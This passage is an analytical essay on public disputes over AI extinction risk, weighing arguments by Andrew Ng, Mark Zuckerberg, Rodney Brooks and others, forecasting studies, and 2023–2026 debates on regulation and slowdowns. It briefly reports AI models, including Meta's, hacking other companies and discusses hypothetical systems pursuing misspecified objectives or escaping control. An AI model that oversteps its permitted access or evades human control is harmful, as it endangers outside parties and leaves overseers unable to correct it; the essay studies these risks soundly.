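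This was an accurate description of commercial AI in 2015, and Ng had built a good deal of it. The phrase "turn evil" was the weak point, because Bostrom had not predicted that a program's character would change. Readers of LessWrong, a forum where many people discussed AI risk, noticed this in the thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI"). One wrote that AIs don't turn evil or depart from their programming, and that the danger was that "their programming deviates from their programmers values". This is the problem of a misspecified objective.

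Ng's distinction between intelligence and sentience has a similar limitation, because Bostrom's argument did not require a superintelligence to have feelings, and Bostrom had left open whether it would. Ng was right that a better speech recogniser is no closer to having feelings, which is a good answer to the films.

### The argument from translation

Ng's evidence that human-level AI needed new algorithms was more original. He told Fusion that English-to-Chinese translation systems had "read" nearly every existing text that people had translated between the two languages. This was far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet the systems translated much worse than people who had seen a small fraction of it. He concluded that "the human's learning algorithm is very different".

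One of his examples for Garling shows why translation was hard. English has one word for a sister, but Chinese has separate words for an elder and a younger one. To choose the right Chinese word, a program needs information about whether the sister is older or younger, which the English sentence may not supply.

The comparison is strong evidence that people learn more from less text. It is weaker evidence that a machine must learn as people do to match them, since a less efficient learner might get there with more data and bigger computers. (Later systems did translate English and Chinese very well after training on far more text than those of 2015.) Ng had reason to take this possibility seriously. He told Harris that computing power and data had driven much of the progress in machine learning, and admitted that this was "an unpopular opinion in academia". He compared the computers to a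 rocket's engine and the data to its fuel. Baidu's speech system also learned from examples to map audio to words without phonemes, the units of sound that engineers had long treated as a necessary step between the two. Ng evidently thought that scale would keep improving supervised learning, but that the other kinds of learning still lacked the right ideas.

He did not claim to know how long those ideas would take. He said AI might turn evil in hundreds of years or in thousands, and added, "I don't know." He also did not think any human ability would stay beyond computers forever. When the Fusion interviewer hoped that creative work was safe, Ng replied that there was more "mysticism" about creativity than necessary and that computers would probably be creative some day.

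### Could anyone do useful work on the problem?

Ng's remaining claim, about what research can achieve, could be true even if the danger were real. A doctor in 1600 could have rightly feared a coming epidemic and still had no useful experiment to do, because nobody had a microscope that could show bacteria.

Researchers need something concrete to study. Mars has no residents, so nobody can measure crowding there, and anyone writing housing rules for it now would have to guess the settlement's size, air supply and form of government. Someone trying to make human-level AI safe in 2015 was in much the same position, because there was no such system to test. If Ng was also right that human-level AI would run on algorithms nobody had invented, safety methods designed for the networks of 2015 might not fit it. The same researchers could instead work on self-driving cars, where they could see and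 correct their mistakes.

One reader in the *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* thread thought Ng's statement was accurate in the ordinary sense of "productive", even for someone who had looked into the subject, but pointed out that Ng had skipped the question of whether the work might be worth doing even if it was unproductive. Another objected that Ng had chosen a problem that would be absurd to work on until several other things had happened, which made the AI problem look absurd too. A third described MIRI's position as "uncertainty means we should not be confident we have all the time we need".

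That last objection is the most damaging, because overpopulation would come with plenty of warning. Settlers would arrive over decades, and anyone could count them. *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* also argues that AI is constantly advancing while Mars stays much the same, so nobody can assume there will be time to correct mistakes. Stuart Russell later compared AI development instead to a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe.

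Ng's argument therefore works better as an explanation of why he chose other work than as advice to a whole field, because even if he doesn't "know how to productively work on that," someone else might.

### Jobs as the more urgent problem

Ng thought people should worry about jobs. He told Garling that the challenge to labour was the biggest problem technology had posed for centuries, citing the 3.5 million truck drivers in the United States whose jobs self-driving vehicles might affect. He wanted government and business leaders to have "a serious conversation" about it. In the Splinter interview, he said he feared that intelligent machines would displace workers much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers.

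In 2016 Ng expected AI to replace jobs "in the next couple of years" and suggested a basic income. He doubted that the United States was ready for one, so he thought paying people to study might work better. When an interviewer from The Ringer (2017) asked about automation, he was glad the question was about "a real issue" instead of the Terminator. Less than three weeks later, at the Stanford Graduate School of Business, he said that the hype about evil AI was helping to whitewash job displacement. He didn't show that attention to evil AI reduced attention to job displacement, and a government can study both.

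Ng has since become less worried about AI's threat to jobs. In *Why there will be no AI jobpocalypse* (2026), published on 8 May in The Batch, the newsletter of his education company DeepLearning.AI, he called stories of mass unemployment "irresponsible and damaging". He pointed out that companies were still hiring software engineers, the workers most affected by AI tools, and that US unemployment was 4.3%. He acknowledged that AI was changing many people's work and that this was stressful. A news item in the same issue cited research by Stanford economists that found falling employment among workers exposed to AI, including software developers. The item concluded that AI's effect on jobs was still unclear.

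### Ng on extinction and regulation, 2023–2026

Ng returned to the subject of extinction in June 2023, after Sam Altman of OpenAI and many other AI leaders signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. "I have to admit, I don't get it," he wrote on Twitter. He accepted that AI brought other risks, including bias, job displacement and concentration of power, according to Fox Business' *Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng argues AI poses no ‘meaningful risk’*. He was less dismissive in a letter to his newsletter's readers, writing that he felt "an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind", partly because he thought highly of some of the people who were worried, and that he planned to consult a few of them.

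By December he had spoken with many of them and still saw no plausible path to extinction. He explained why in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, using aliens instead of Mars as his comparison. He wrote that he couldn't prove AI would not kill everyone, just as he couldn't prove that radio waves from Earth would not lead aliens here to wipe people out. In 2014, Hawking and his co-authors had argued the opposite by imagining aliens who had told humanity they were coming.

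Ng also did something he had not done in 2015, which was to put numbers on the danger. He broke one scenario for the next 100 years into steps and estimated each:

| Step | Ng's estimate |
|---|---|
| A leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity | Less than 0.1% |
| Other leading systems fail to notice it and raise the alarm or stop it | Less than 1% |
| The system gains the means to kill everyone | Less than 1% |

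Multiplying the three figures (0.1% × 1% × 1%) gives one chance in 10 million per century. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable.

The method is reasonable, but the answer depends heavily on the inputs. An estimate of 10% for each step would give one chance in 1,000, which is 10,000 times higher. Each figure must also be the probability of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. A system that could hide its goal from other systems would probably also be better than most at acquiring dangerous means, so the later steps become more likely once the earlier ones have happened. Ng illustrated the first step with an AI that is asked to reduce carbon emissions and decides to get rid of people. This example involves neither sentience nor a machine turning evil, so it is much closer to Bostrom's paperclips than to the killer robots of 2015.

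Ng wanted rules for applications of AI, such as medical devices and self-driving cars, but not for the underlying technology. He opposed measuring a model's risk by the amount of computation behind it, and compared this to regulating electric motors by horsepower when either a large or a small one could power an armed drone. The comparison works well for misuse, but it assumes that the danger always comes from what people choose to do with the machine, and Bostrom's argument was about machines that pursue their own objectives. Ng also wrote that large companies were spreading fear to get rules that would "pull up the ladder" and keep out new competitors and open-source software.

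In the same statement, he asked for more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy and other agencies to develop realistic risk scenarios, including catastrophic ones, and estimate their probability. In 2015 he had not known how to work productively on the problem, but in 2023 he was recommending a research programme to measure the risk, though not to control a superintelligence. The change fits the strongest version of his old argument, since researchers by then had capable general-purpose systems to examine.

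His timeline has also become shorter. He had said in Stanford News' *Stanford's Robot Makers* that general intelligence in machines might be hundreds or thousands of years away. By March 2026 he was saying "decades", according to QOSHE's *Andrew Ng Says AGI Is Decades Away* (2026). Overpopulation on Mars, a planet nobody has visited, is a poor comparison for a problem that may arrive within the lifetime of people now working on AI.

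Ng still rejects the warnings. In his letter of May 2026, he wrote that fears of extinction had started to "lose their teeth". On 17 September he told Bloomberg TV that they were "much more science fiction than science" and that the industry was stoking them for publicity and to shape regulation, as it had earlier in the boom. In *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, Constantin (2026) traced the new wave of alarm to a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic nine days earlier and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. The resignation post reached 150 million views. Constantin found that people were imitating one another and saw no sign of coordination. The industry's interest in publicity and regulation does not explain well why an employee would resign and publicly accuse the company, though companies may well profit from frightening claims about their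 products.

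## Mark Zuckerberg's disagreement with Elon Musk

The quarrel between Zuckerberg and Musk began at a private dinner nearly three years before they criticised each other in public in July 2017, though people often date it to the later exchange. Zuckerberg gave his reasons in a livestream, a conference talk, a newspaper interview and replies to comments on Facebook. He explained himself less fully than Ng and, unlike Brooks, did not set out his view in an essay.

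### The dinner in Palo Alto

On 19 November 2014, less than a month after Musk's "demon" remark at MIT, Zuckerberg invited him to dinner at his home in Palo Alto, California. Two senior researchers from Facebook's AI laboratory and two other executives joined them, and the Facebook group tried to convince Musk that he was wrong. Yann LeCun, who was there, recalled Musk answering, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous." Metz first reported the dinner in June 2018. Neither Musk nor Zuckerberg would discuss it in detail, so the main evidence of what was said is LeCun's recollection, which includes Musk's conclusion but not either side's arguments.

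A few weeks later Musk phoned LeCun to ask for the names of AI researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars. The request was consistent with what he had said at dinner, because a self-driving car needs only narrow AI. Musk also wanted self-driving cars, which Zuckerberg later accused critics of AI of opposing.

In February 2014, LeCun told Piatetsky (2014), in *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun*, "We will have intelligent machines. It's clearly a matter of time." He explained his views at greater length early in 2015, when the journalist Lee Gomes interviewed him for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Gomes asked about the singularity, the idea that accelerating technical progress will soon transform human life beyond recognition. LeCun replied that the beginning of an S-shaped curve looks much like exponential growth. Progress that seems to accelerate without end may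 therefore run into a physical, economic or social limit and level off.

He also complained about hype. His least favorite description of deep learning was that it "works just like the brain", and he reminded Gomes that AI had been through several "winters" because people had promised things they could not deliver. Rough Type's *Brains, real and metaphorical* reproduced the passage. An AI winter is a period when disappointed funders withdraw their money. A researcher who had lived through one had good reason to dislike extravagant predictions, both optimistic ones and predictions of extinction.

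Even so, LeCun did not dismiss the long-term question. He said that people with the resources of Musk, Zuckerberg or Google's founders had to ask what technology would be like in 10, 20 or 30 years, which led them to think about ethics and the progress of AI. When Gomes suggested that people would never download their consciousness into computers, LeCun would not say "never", but he said some things were so far off that "there's no reason to worry about it just now". In a recorded talk, he reportedly agreed with Musk that human-level AI would raise important issues once it was near, and thought that people should discuss them but not act yet.

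This position was more moderate than Zuckerberg's public one. It relies on experts recognising in time that human-level AI is near, and LeCun himself misjudged how close a strong Go program was.

### From a joke to an open quarrel

Seven months after the dinner, Zuckerberg was still treating the subject lightly in public. On 30 June 2015 he spent an hour answering questions on Facebook from people including Hawking and the actor Arnold Schwarzenegger, according to Facebook's *Highlights from Q&A with Mark* (2015). Schwarzenegger, whose new *Terminator* film was opening that week, asked about Zuckerberg's exercise routine and added, "By the way, will the machines win?" Zuckerberg answered, "No, the machines don't win," according to TheWrap's *5 Takeaways From Mark Zuckerberg’s Facebook Q&A*.

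Zuckerberg's criticism became more serious on 3 January 2016, when he announced that he would spend the year programming a simple AI to run his house. Replying to comments on the post, he wrote that some people "fear-monger about how AI is a huge danger". He found the danger "far-fetched" and "much less likely than disasters due to widespread disease, violence, etc." He added that people could build AI "so it works for us and helps us". Smith (2016), in *Mark Zuckerberg Is Making His Own Personal AI Helper*, also reported that a follower asked Zuckerberg not to accidentally create Skynet, the computer network that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, and that Zuckerberg promised to be careful.

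In February he told the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona that "we're nowhere near understanding how intelligence actually works". He said that most existing AI recognised patterns, for example to keep a car in its lane or diagnose skin cancer from an image. TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg on AI* (2016) described Musk and Hawking as mainly worried about the militarisation of AI, though neither had said so in 2014.

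Later that month Zuckerberg was in Berlin to receive an award from the publisher Axel Springer. Its chief executive, Mathias Döpfner, interviewed him for the newspaper *Welt am Sonntag*, and Baltic Media's *Mark Zuckerberg* reprinted part of the interview. Zuckerberg called Musk's warnings "hysterical", according to Fox Business' *Mark Zuckerberg Thinks Elon Musk is Wrong on AI*. He also argued that machines serve people by default and would continue to unless their builders "really mess something up".

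Fox Business pointed out that Facebook had a financial interest in AI. The company already used AI to choose posts for users' feeds, filter spam and describe photographs to blind people, and it was planning chatbots for businesses. Musk had said that he was increasingly inclined to favour regulatory oversight of AI, which could have restricted all these uses. Facebook's financial interest is a reason to examine Zuckerberg's arguments closely, though it does not make them wrong.

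In their best-known exchange, in July 2017, Musk told the National Governors Association that AI was a "fundamental risk to the existence of civilization" and asked for regulation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg clash over the future of artificial intelligence*, he complained that people would not react until they saw "robots going down the street killing people", an image from the popular version of the warning.

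During a live broadcast from his backyard on Sunday 23 July, Zuckerberg read out a viewer's question about Musk's fear of AI, Clifford reported for CNBC. Zuckerberg said that he did not understand "naysayers" who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios", and called their attitude "pretty irresponsible". He predicted that AI would improve people's quality of life in many ways within five to ten years, Axios (2017) reported. His main argument was that anyone who argues against AI is arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis for the sick. "I just don't see how in good conscience some people can do that," he said.

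Musk replied on Twitter early on Tuesday, "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited." The same day, Zuckerberg wrote about a Facebook AI paper that had won a prize at a leading computer-vision conference, which Fortune (2017) took as an indirect answer. Neither message contained an argument about superintelligence. Musk gave no example of what Zuckerberg had misunderstood, and the prize showed only that Facebook employed good researchers, which Musk had not disputed.

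### What Zuckerberg's reasons could support

Zuckerberg was right in 2016 that nobody understood how intelligence works. To conclude that human-level AI must be far away, he also had to assume that people cannot build what they do not understand. Facebook's own products were evidence against that assumption, because its engineers had trained useful systems without being able to explain how those systems reached their answers. According to Metz, Zuckerberg told Congress in April 2018 that many of the company's AI systems "make decisions in ways that people don't really understand", and called this a central question for the next decade and beyond. The lack of understanding therefore did not mean that human-level AI was far away, and it made the behaviour of a more capable system harder to predict.

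The comparison with disease was more successful as a forecast. The Covid-19 pandemic began four years after Zuckerberg's comment and killed millions of people, while no AI disaster of that kind has happened. But the order in which dangers arrive is a poor guide to how to divide effort among them. A government can stockpile vaccines and also pay some people to study a less likely danger, and it has more reason to do so if that danger could kill everyone and hardly anyone is working on it.

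Zuckerberg's claim that machines serve people by default depends on how easily a builder could "really mess something up", and Bostrom's argument about objectives starts from that question. LeCun was optimistic because he thought AI would lack an instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in.

### The argument from benefits

Zuckerberg most often emphasized the good that AI could do. He argued that self-driving cars might prevent accidents and diagnostic software might catch diseases early, so people would die if alarm slowed either one. Someone could accept this argument without believing that the danger from superintelligence is small or distant.

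Russell replied to Zuckerberg in October 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He found it bizarre to call everyone who mentioned a risk an opponent of AI, and asked whether nuclear safety engineers were "against electricity". He also thought Zuckerberg had the argument backwards. He argued that people were investing in AI because of its benefits, so without them there would be no danger of anyone reaching human-level AI, and that "if the risks are not successfully mitigated, there will be no benefits".

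Russell used nuclear power as a historical example. After the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, several European countries gave up nuclear power or announced plans to do so. From 1991 to 2010, the industry added about a tenth as much net capacity per year as it had just before Chernobyl. On this view, someone who wants people to benefit from a technology should want its engineers to look for what could go wrong.

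Russell's reply is convincing against the words Zuckerberg used. Zuckerberg's phrase "arguing against AI" covered both the narrow AI in a car and a future superintelligence, although Musk was selling the first while warning about the second. In 2018 Musk used a version of Zuckerberg's argument when he criticised journalists, on a Tesla earnings call, for covering crashes of cars with autonomous technology and neglecting the deaths it could prevent. Zuckerberg had also called for much the same care as Russell. Lui (2017) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Elon Musk Is Drumming Up ‘Doomsday Scenarios’* that he said in the same livestream, "you need to be careful about how you build it".

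Zuckerberg could have given a better answer by pointing out that Musk was asking for swift government regulation by July 2017, and that regulation, unlike a warning, can delay useful products. The history of nuclear power also offers some support for Zuckerberg, because it shows that excessive fear of a technology can be deadly too. Where countries burned coal instead, air pollution killed many more people than nuclear plants would have, even counting accidents.

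A rough calculation shows what this answer would have to establish. About 1.3 million people a year were dying on the world's roads at the time. Suppose that self-driving cars would eventually prevent half of those deaths, and that regulation prompted by fears of superintelligence delayed them by one year. The delay would cost about 650,000 lives. With a world population of 7.5 billion, it would save more lives than it cost only if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than this amount:

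650,000 ÷ 7.5 billion ≈ 0.009%, or about one chance in 11,500

If Ng's later estimate of one chance in 10 million per century is right, the delay would do far more harm than good, because removing the whole risk would save an average of only 750 lives. Someone who puts the risk at 1% would accept the delay if it removed even a hundredth of that risk. (The calculation leaves out future generations, and counting them would strengthen the case for caution.) So the benefits of AI are not enough to show that worry is irresponsible. That also depends on how large the danger is and whether delay would reduce it, and Zuckerberg said little about either in the livestream.

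The calculation also assumes that acting against the distant danger delays the near benefit. Regulating all AI might do that. But a few million dollars for research on safe objectives would hardly affect a carmaker, and a rule that applied only to the most capable general-purpose systems would not affect most narrow products.

### Musk's own laboratories

Although Musk feared superintelligence, he helped create OpenAI in 2015, an independent laboratory whose explicit goal, in Metz's account, was to build superintelligence with safeguards to keep it from getting out of control. In January 2017 he joined a panel on superintelligence at a Future of Life Institute conference in Asilomar, California. The nine panellists took turns answering whether superintelligence was possible. The others all said yes. Musk said "No", and the audience laughed because everyone knew he believed it was. He later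 told them, "We are headed toward either superintelligence or civilization ending."

Musk suggested that people could live alongside superintelligence by connecting their brains directly to machines. A few months after the conference, he unveiled Neuralink, a company with $100 million of backing that aimed to build such a connection. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, told Metz that he considered both Musk's and Zuckerberg's views extreme.

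Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that asked laboratories to pause training the most powerful AI systems for six months, and that July he announced a new AI company, xAI, which has since become part of SpaceX.

Musk could have acted this way and still believed his warnings, because someone who expects others to build superintelligence anyway can sincerely think it better for a careful laboratory to build it first. But each new laboratory adds a competitor, and competition leaves everyone less time to be careful. Musk's conduct is therefore a reason to doubt his remedy, but it is weak evidence about whether the danger is real.

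### Zuckerberg's pursuit of superintelligence

Zuckerberg's position changed more, because in 2016 he had spoken as though such machines were far out of reach. By the summer of 2025 his company, now called Meta, had a superintelligence laboratory. On 30 July he published an essay about "personal superintelligence". MacDailyNews' *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg* (2025) reported on the essay under a headline that called superintelligence "now in sight".

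Zuckerberg had already begun to qualify his optimism about releasing models. In 2024 he argued that open-source AI, whose components anyone can download and modify, was necessary for a good future because it kept power out of the hands of a few companies. But he also said on a podcast that year that it might not be safe to release a model this way after a significant change in capabilities, according to Fortune (2025).

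In July 2026, Zuckerberg wrote in The Wall Street Journal that the defining question was no longer whether superintelligence would exist but who would have access to it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). He made the full case on 10 August in *The Future is for Everyone*, a 6,500-word essay on Meta's website. He expected people to be using superintelligence within "the next few years", but was surprised that so many AI developers talked of doom. He could not see why people who expected AI to put most workers out of a job and make humans largely irrelevant were rushing to build it.

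The essay has a more developed argument about safety than anything Zuckerberg said between 2015 and 2017. He listed among the risks misuse in cyberattacks and biology, surveillance, and losing human control of superintelligence. He rejected what he took to be the usual solution, taking enough time to perfect one benevolent superintelligence. He argued that people have conflicting values, so any single system would have to favour some of them over others. *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI* (Knapp, 2026), published a fortnight earlier, quoted him calling a single superintelligence aligned with everyone "literally impossible".

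Zuckerberg's alternative was to give everyone a superintelligence and let people check one another, as they do in a democracy. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argued, that person could win in court even when they were in the wrong. He expected that if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. Similarly, he argued that if only one person had superintelligent hacking software, they could break into almost anything, but that if everyone had it, people would use it to find and repair security weaknesses everywhere.

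This is a serious argument against letting one company or government control the only superintelligence, which is also a frightening prospect in Bostrom's scenario of a single leading project. But it does not address the main problem Bostrom raised. Zuckerberg's example assumes that each lawyer does what its client wants. If the lawyers pursued misspecified objectives, giving one to everybody would produce more uncontrolled systems, and their errors would not necessarily cancel out. The technology newsletter Platformer similarly objected that Zuckerberg had redefined AI safety as a question of who holds power, when the systems were already proving hard to control.

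Recent evidence supported that objection. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reported that AI models had hacked other companies at least three times, and that one of the models was Meta's. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, asked what made Meta think that it or anyone else could control something far smarter and faster than people. He wanted governments to arrange a pause. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is important, but thought that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems.

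Mutual checks are also a more persuasive answer to some dangers than to others. Defenders can repair a weakness in software within hours, and Zuckerberg noted that the AI company Hugging Face had used open models to patch its systems after an attack. But a new pathogen could spread faster than anyone could make and distribute a vaccine, no matter how many people had the same software as the attacker. Zuckerberg wrote that this risk called for "additional humility" because there were few precedents. He observed that people had been able to synthesise harmful compounds for decades and had rarely caused a major problem. During that period, however, the work required scarce expertise, which he proposes to make widely available.

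He did recommend that AI companies take precautions by helping governments strengthen critical infrastructure and sharing unfinished models with them, so that government engineers could find and fix security problems before release.

### On opposite sides again in 2026

Zuckerberg and Musk took opposing positions again in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay arguing that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they make their models more capable. He feared that AI systems able to improve themselves would outpace companies' ability to control them. Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both backed the call (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Prior, 2026, *Musk Backs Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*).

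Zuckerberg (2026) disagreed three days later in a post on X (formerly Twitter). He argued that each company already had good reasons not to move faster than was safe. People would not want agents that failed to do what they asked, so any laboratory that neglected alignment (making a model do what people intend) would fall behind. Companies also faced "significant liability" for harm. Meta had delayed its AI agent, Muse, by several months to work on safety and security, and had not first asked its rivals to do the same. It had also committed most of its computing power to serving people instead of racing towards AI that improves itself.

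In 2016 Zuckerberg thought machines would serve people unless someone made a serious mistake. Now he was describing the pressures that would stop companies from making one. Those pressures are real, and the delay to Muse shows a company giving up time for safety. They work best when customers can see the fault and leave. But a customer may be satisfied with an agent that breaks into someone else's computers to do its job, and may not notice a fault that appears only in rare conditions. Liability helps protect outsiders, but only up to what a company can pay. Meta had the same incentives in the summer, and they did not prevent its model from hacking another company.

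Amodei and Zuckerberg also disagreed about what happens to a company that slows down alone. Zuckerberg thought such a company would gain from a more trustworthy product. Amodei wanted companies and governments to coordinate, and proposed giving outside evaluators access badges, company laptops and "ongoing, employee-like access" to AI laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to this, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Zuckerberg wrote that Meta already used independent evaluators in several areas and that other companies could "just do this too".

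The argument that slowing AI would delay its benefits came up again, with an answer that had not been available in 2017. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, reported that Amodei told a conference on 15 September that companies were using perhaps only 5% or 10% of the value of existing AI. If that is roughly right, hospitals and carmakers could keep finding new uses for current models while laboratories spent longer on the next ones, and a slowdown would cause fewer deaths than Zuckerberg's argument suggests. Some benefits would still come later, including any cures that only a more capable system could find.

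Musk kept expanding his AI projects while supporting a slowdown. In the same week, he was living in a trailer to oversee xAI's largest expansion so far, and on 22 November he was promoting SpaceX's plans for superintelligence.

On that day Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, also gave a warning, just after an Anthropic employee had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, produced with the company's model Claude. Wang wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of unconstrained self-improvement by AI, or of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. According to Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, he also criticised the "lazy thinking" of people in the industry who treat superintelligence as inevitable. Four months earlier,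 Zuckerberg had written that the existence of superintelligence was no longer the question.

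## First dispute: how far off human-level AI was, and whether builders could tell

In 2014 Brooks wrote that nobody knew when human-level AI would arrive, and also that AI able to threaten people was most likely centuries away. He supported the first claim with a study by Stuart Armstrong, of Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Kaj Sotala, of MIRI, but the study does not support the second.

### What the study of 95 predictions found

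Two researchers at MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, had collected 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed those 95 after Armstrong had reduced each to a single year. He used the midpoint if someone had given a range, and the stated year if someone had given one with a 50% chance.

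The predicted dates often differed by 50 years. The most common choice was 16 to 25 years ahead, which accounted for 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert and 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. One explanation is that such a date makes a researcher's work look important but comes too late to embarrass the researcher. Armstrong and Sotala also tested an old joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save themselves from dying. They found it was wrong, since only 12 of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the person's life expectancy fell within five years of the expected death.

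Brooks concluded that people "just guess" and that most predictions so far had been wrong. The data did not support the second claim, because only 15 of the 95 predictions had failed by 2012 and most of the others were for later dates.

Brooks also repeated Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts and non-experts made similar predictions, which turned out to rest on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. They had instead used a column that recorded how each person reached the prediction, with "expert authority" as one of the possible methods. Brooks was in the data at least twice, once as an expert and once as a non-expert. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, confirmed the error and attributed it to a misunderstanding about the coding.

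Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the kind of person who made them. Among mainstream AI researchers, 27% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead and 23% were for more than 75 years ahead. Among researchers who specialised in human-level AI, the figures were 54% and 8%. This difference does not show that either group was more accurate. The dates were still widely spread after the correction, and that spread was Brooks's best evidence that nobody knew how far off human-level AI was.

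### From "nobody knows" to "centuries"

Sotala pointed out the contradiction to Brooks in a blog comment that MIRI reprinted. He thought the study showed that "we shouldn’t be too confident in our predictions in either direction".

Rob Bensinger, who wrote MIRI's essay, compared the problem with predicting flight. Someone in 1850 who knew about the many failed flying machines had good reason to doubt that people would fly within 60 years, though the Wright brothers did so 53 years later. But that person had no good reason to be sure that flight was centuries away, because not knowing how to do something is different from knowing that it can't be done. Bensinger accepted that AI researchers might instead be like someone in 1750, with a much longer wait ahead. To tell which position they were in, they would need to understand human-level AI quite well already.

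A better defence of Brooks is that he had listed things AI lacked, including common sense, an understanding of people and skilful hands. With so much missing, he could reasonably rule out human-level AI arriving soon, even if nobody could predict when any of these gaps would be closed.

How strong this defence is depends on how the missing parts are related. Suppose that human-level AI needs four breakthroughs, and that each is equally likely to come in any year, with an average wait of 25 years. The chance of having all four within 20 years is then:

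| How the breakthroughs are related | Chance of all four within 20 years |
|---|---|
| Work on each can start only after the previous one | About 1% |
| People can work on all four at once | About 9% |
| One discovery provides all four | About 55% |

The inputs are invented, but the differences between the rows are large. Brooks's confidence would be reasonable in the first case, and more so if there were obstacles he hadn't listed. But he gave no argument that the breakthroughs had to come separately. For many mental abilities, language models turned out to be closer to the third case. Training a network to predict text gave it some ability to translate, answer questions, write programs and use common sense, all at once, though it did not give robots manual dexterity.

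Armstrong and Sotala made a related distinction between "grind", which is progress through work and money, and insight. Managers can estimate how long grind will take, but nobody can predict when an insight will come. Their example was the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Claude proved it in November 2026, 14 years after their paper. If human-level AI needed insights, as both Brooks and Ng believed, that was a reason to think it might arrive either earlier or later than expected.

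### Did building AI make people better forecasters?

The builders often also argued that they understood the technology and the people giving the warnings did not. In Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), the writer Ramez Naam pointed out that Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates were not AI researchers, and he collected reassuring statements from people who were. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* with a list of prominent researchers who had warned of the danger themselves.

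*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) drew on research about when experts have good judgment. Experts do well when they perform the same task many times and soon learn whether they were right. An engineer who predicts whether a robot will drop a cup finds out in seconds. Human-level AI had never arrived, so nobody had had that kind of practice in predicting when it would. Brooks therefore had real authority about what robots could do in 2014 and much less about what they would do in 2060. Musk and Hawking were no better placed to predict 2060, and they lacked his authority on current robots.

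Armstrong and colleagues gave the example of a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, proposed in 1955 by the mathematician John McCarthy and three other leading scientists. The four expected "a significant advance" on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. They were as expert as anyone alive, but they badly underestimated the difficulty. Ten years later Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, correctly predicted that the optimism would fade. He noticed how much people depend on context and on mental processes they are unaware of. The example weakens the claim that builders know best, but it supports Brooks, because Dreyfus was right to be sceptical.

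Experts have also been too pessimistic. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, gave the example of Lord Rutherford, perhaps the world's leading nuclear physicist. On 11 September 1933 Rutherford called the idea of getting energy from atoms "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This one case shows how quickly a missing idea can turn up, though not that experts are usually wrong.

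People can also build AI without studying the argument that it is dangerous. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) presents a survey of 111 AI experts. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the standard name for Bostrom's claim that different final goals lead to the same instrumental goals. The least worried experts tended to know the least about such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who are already worried may seek them out.

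Both sides had a financial reason to shade their forecasts. Alarming forecasts made regulation more likely, which could hurt companies that sold AI in 2015. But a company can also attract investors by suggesting that a revolution is close. Yoshua Bengio complained in an interview with Knight (2016), in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, that companies liked the story that "AI is almost here" and that they would deliver it. Safety organisations raise more money when people think the danger is serious. These incentives conflict, so knowing that someone has a financial interest does not show whether their date is too early or too late.

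### What surveys of AI researchers found

Surveys can help show whether Brooks, Ng and Zuckerberg held views typical of their field. In 2006, strong scepticism about human-level AI was normal, at least among those surveyed at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop. The organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never".

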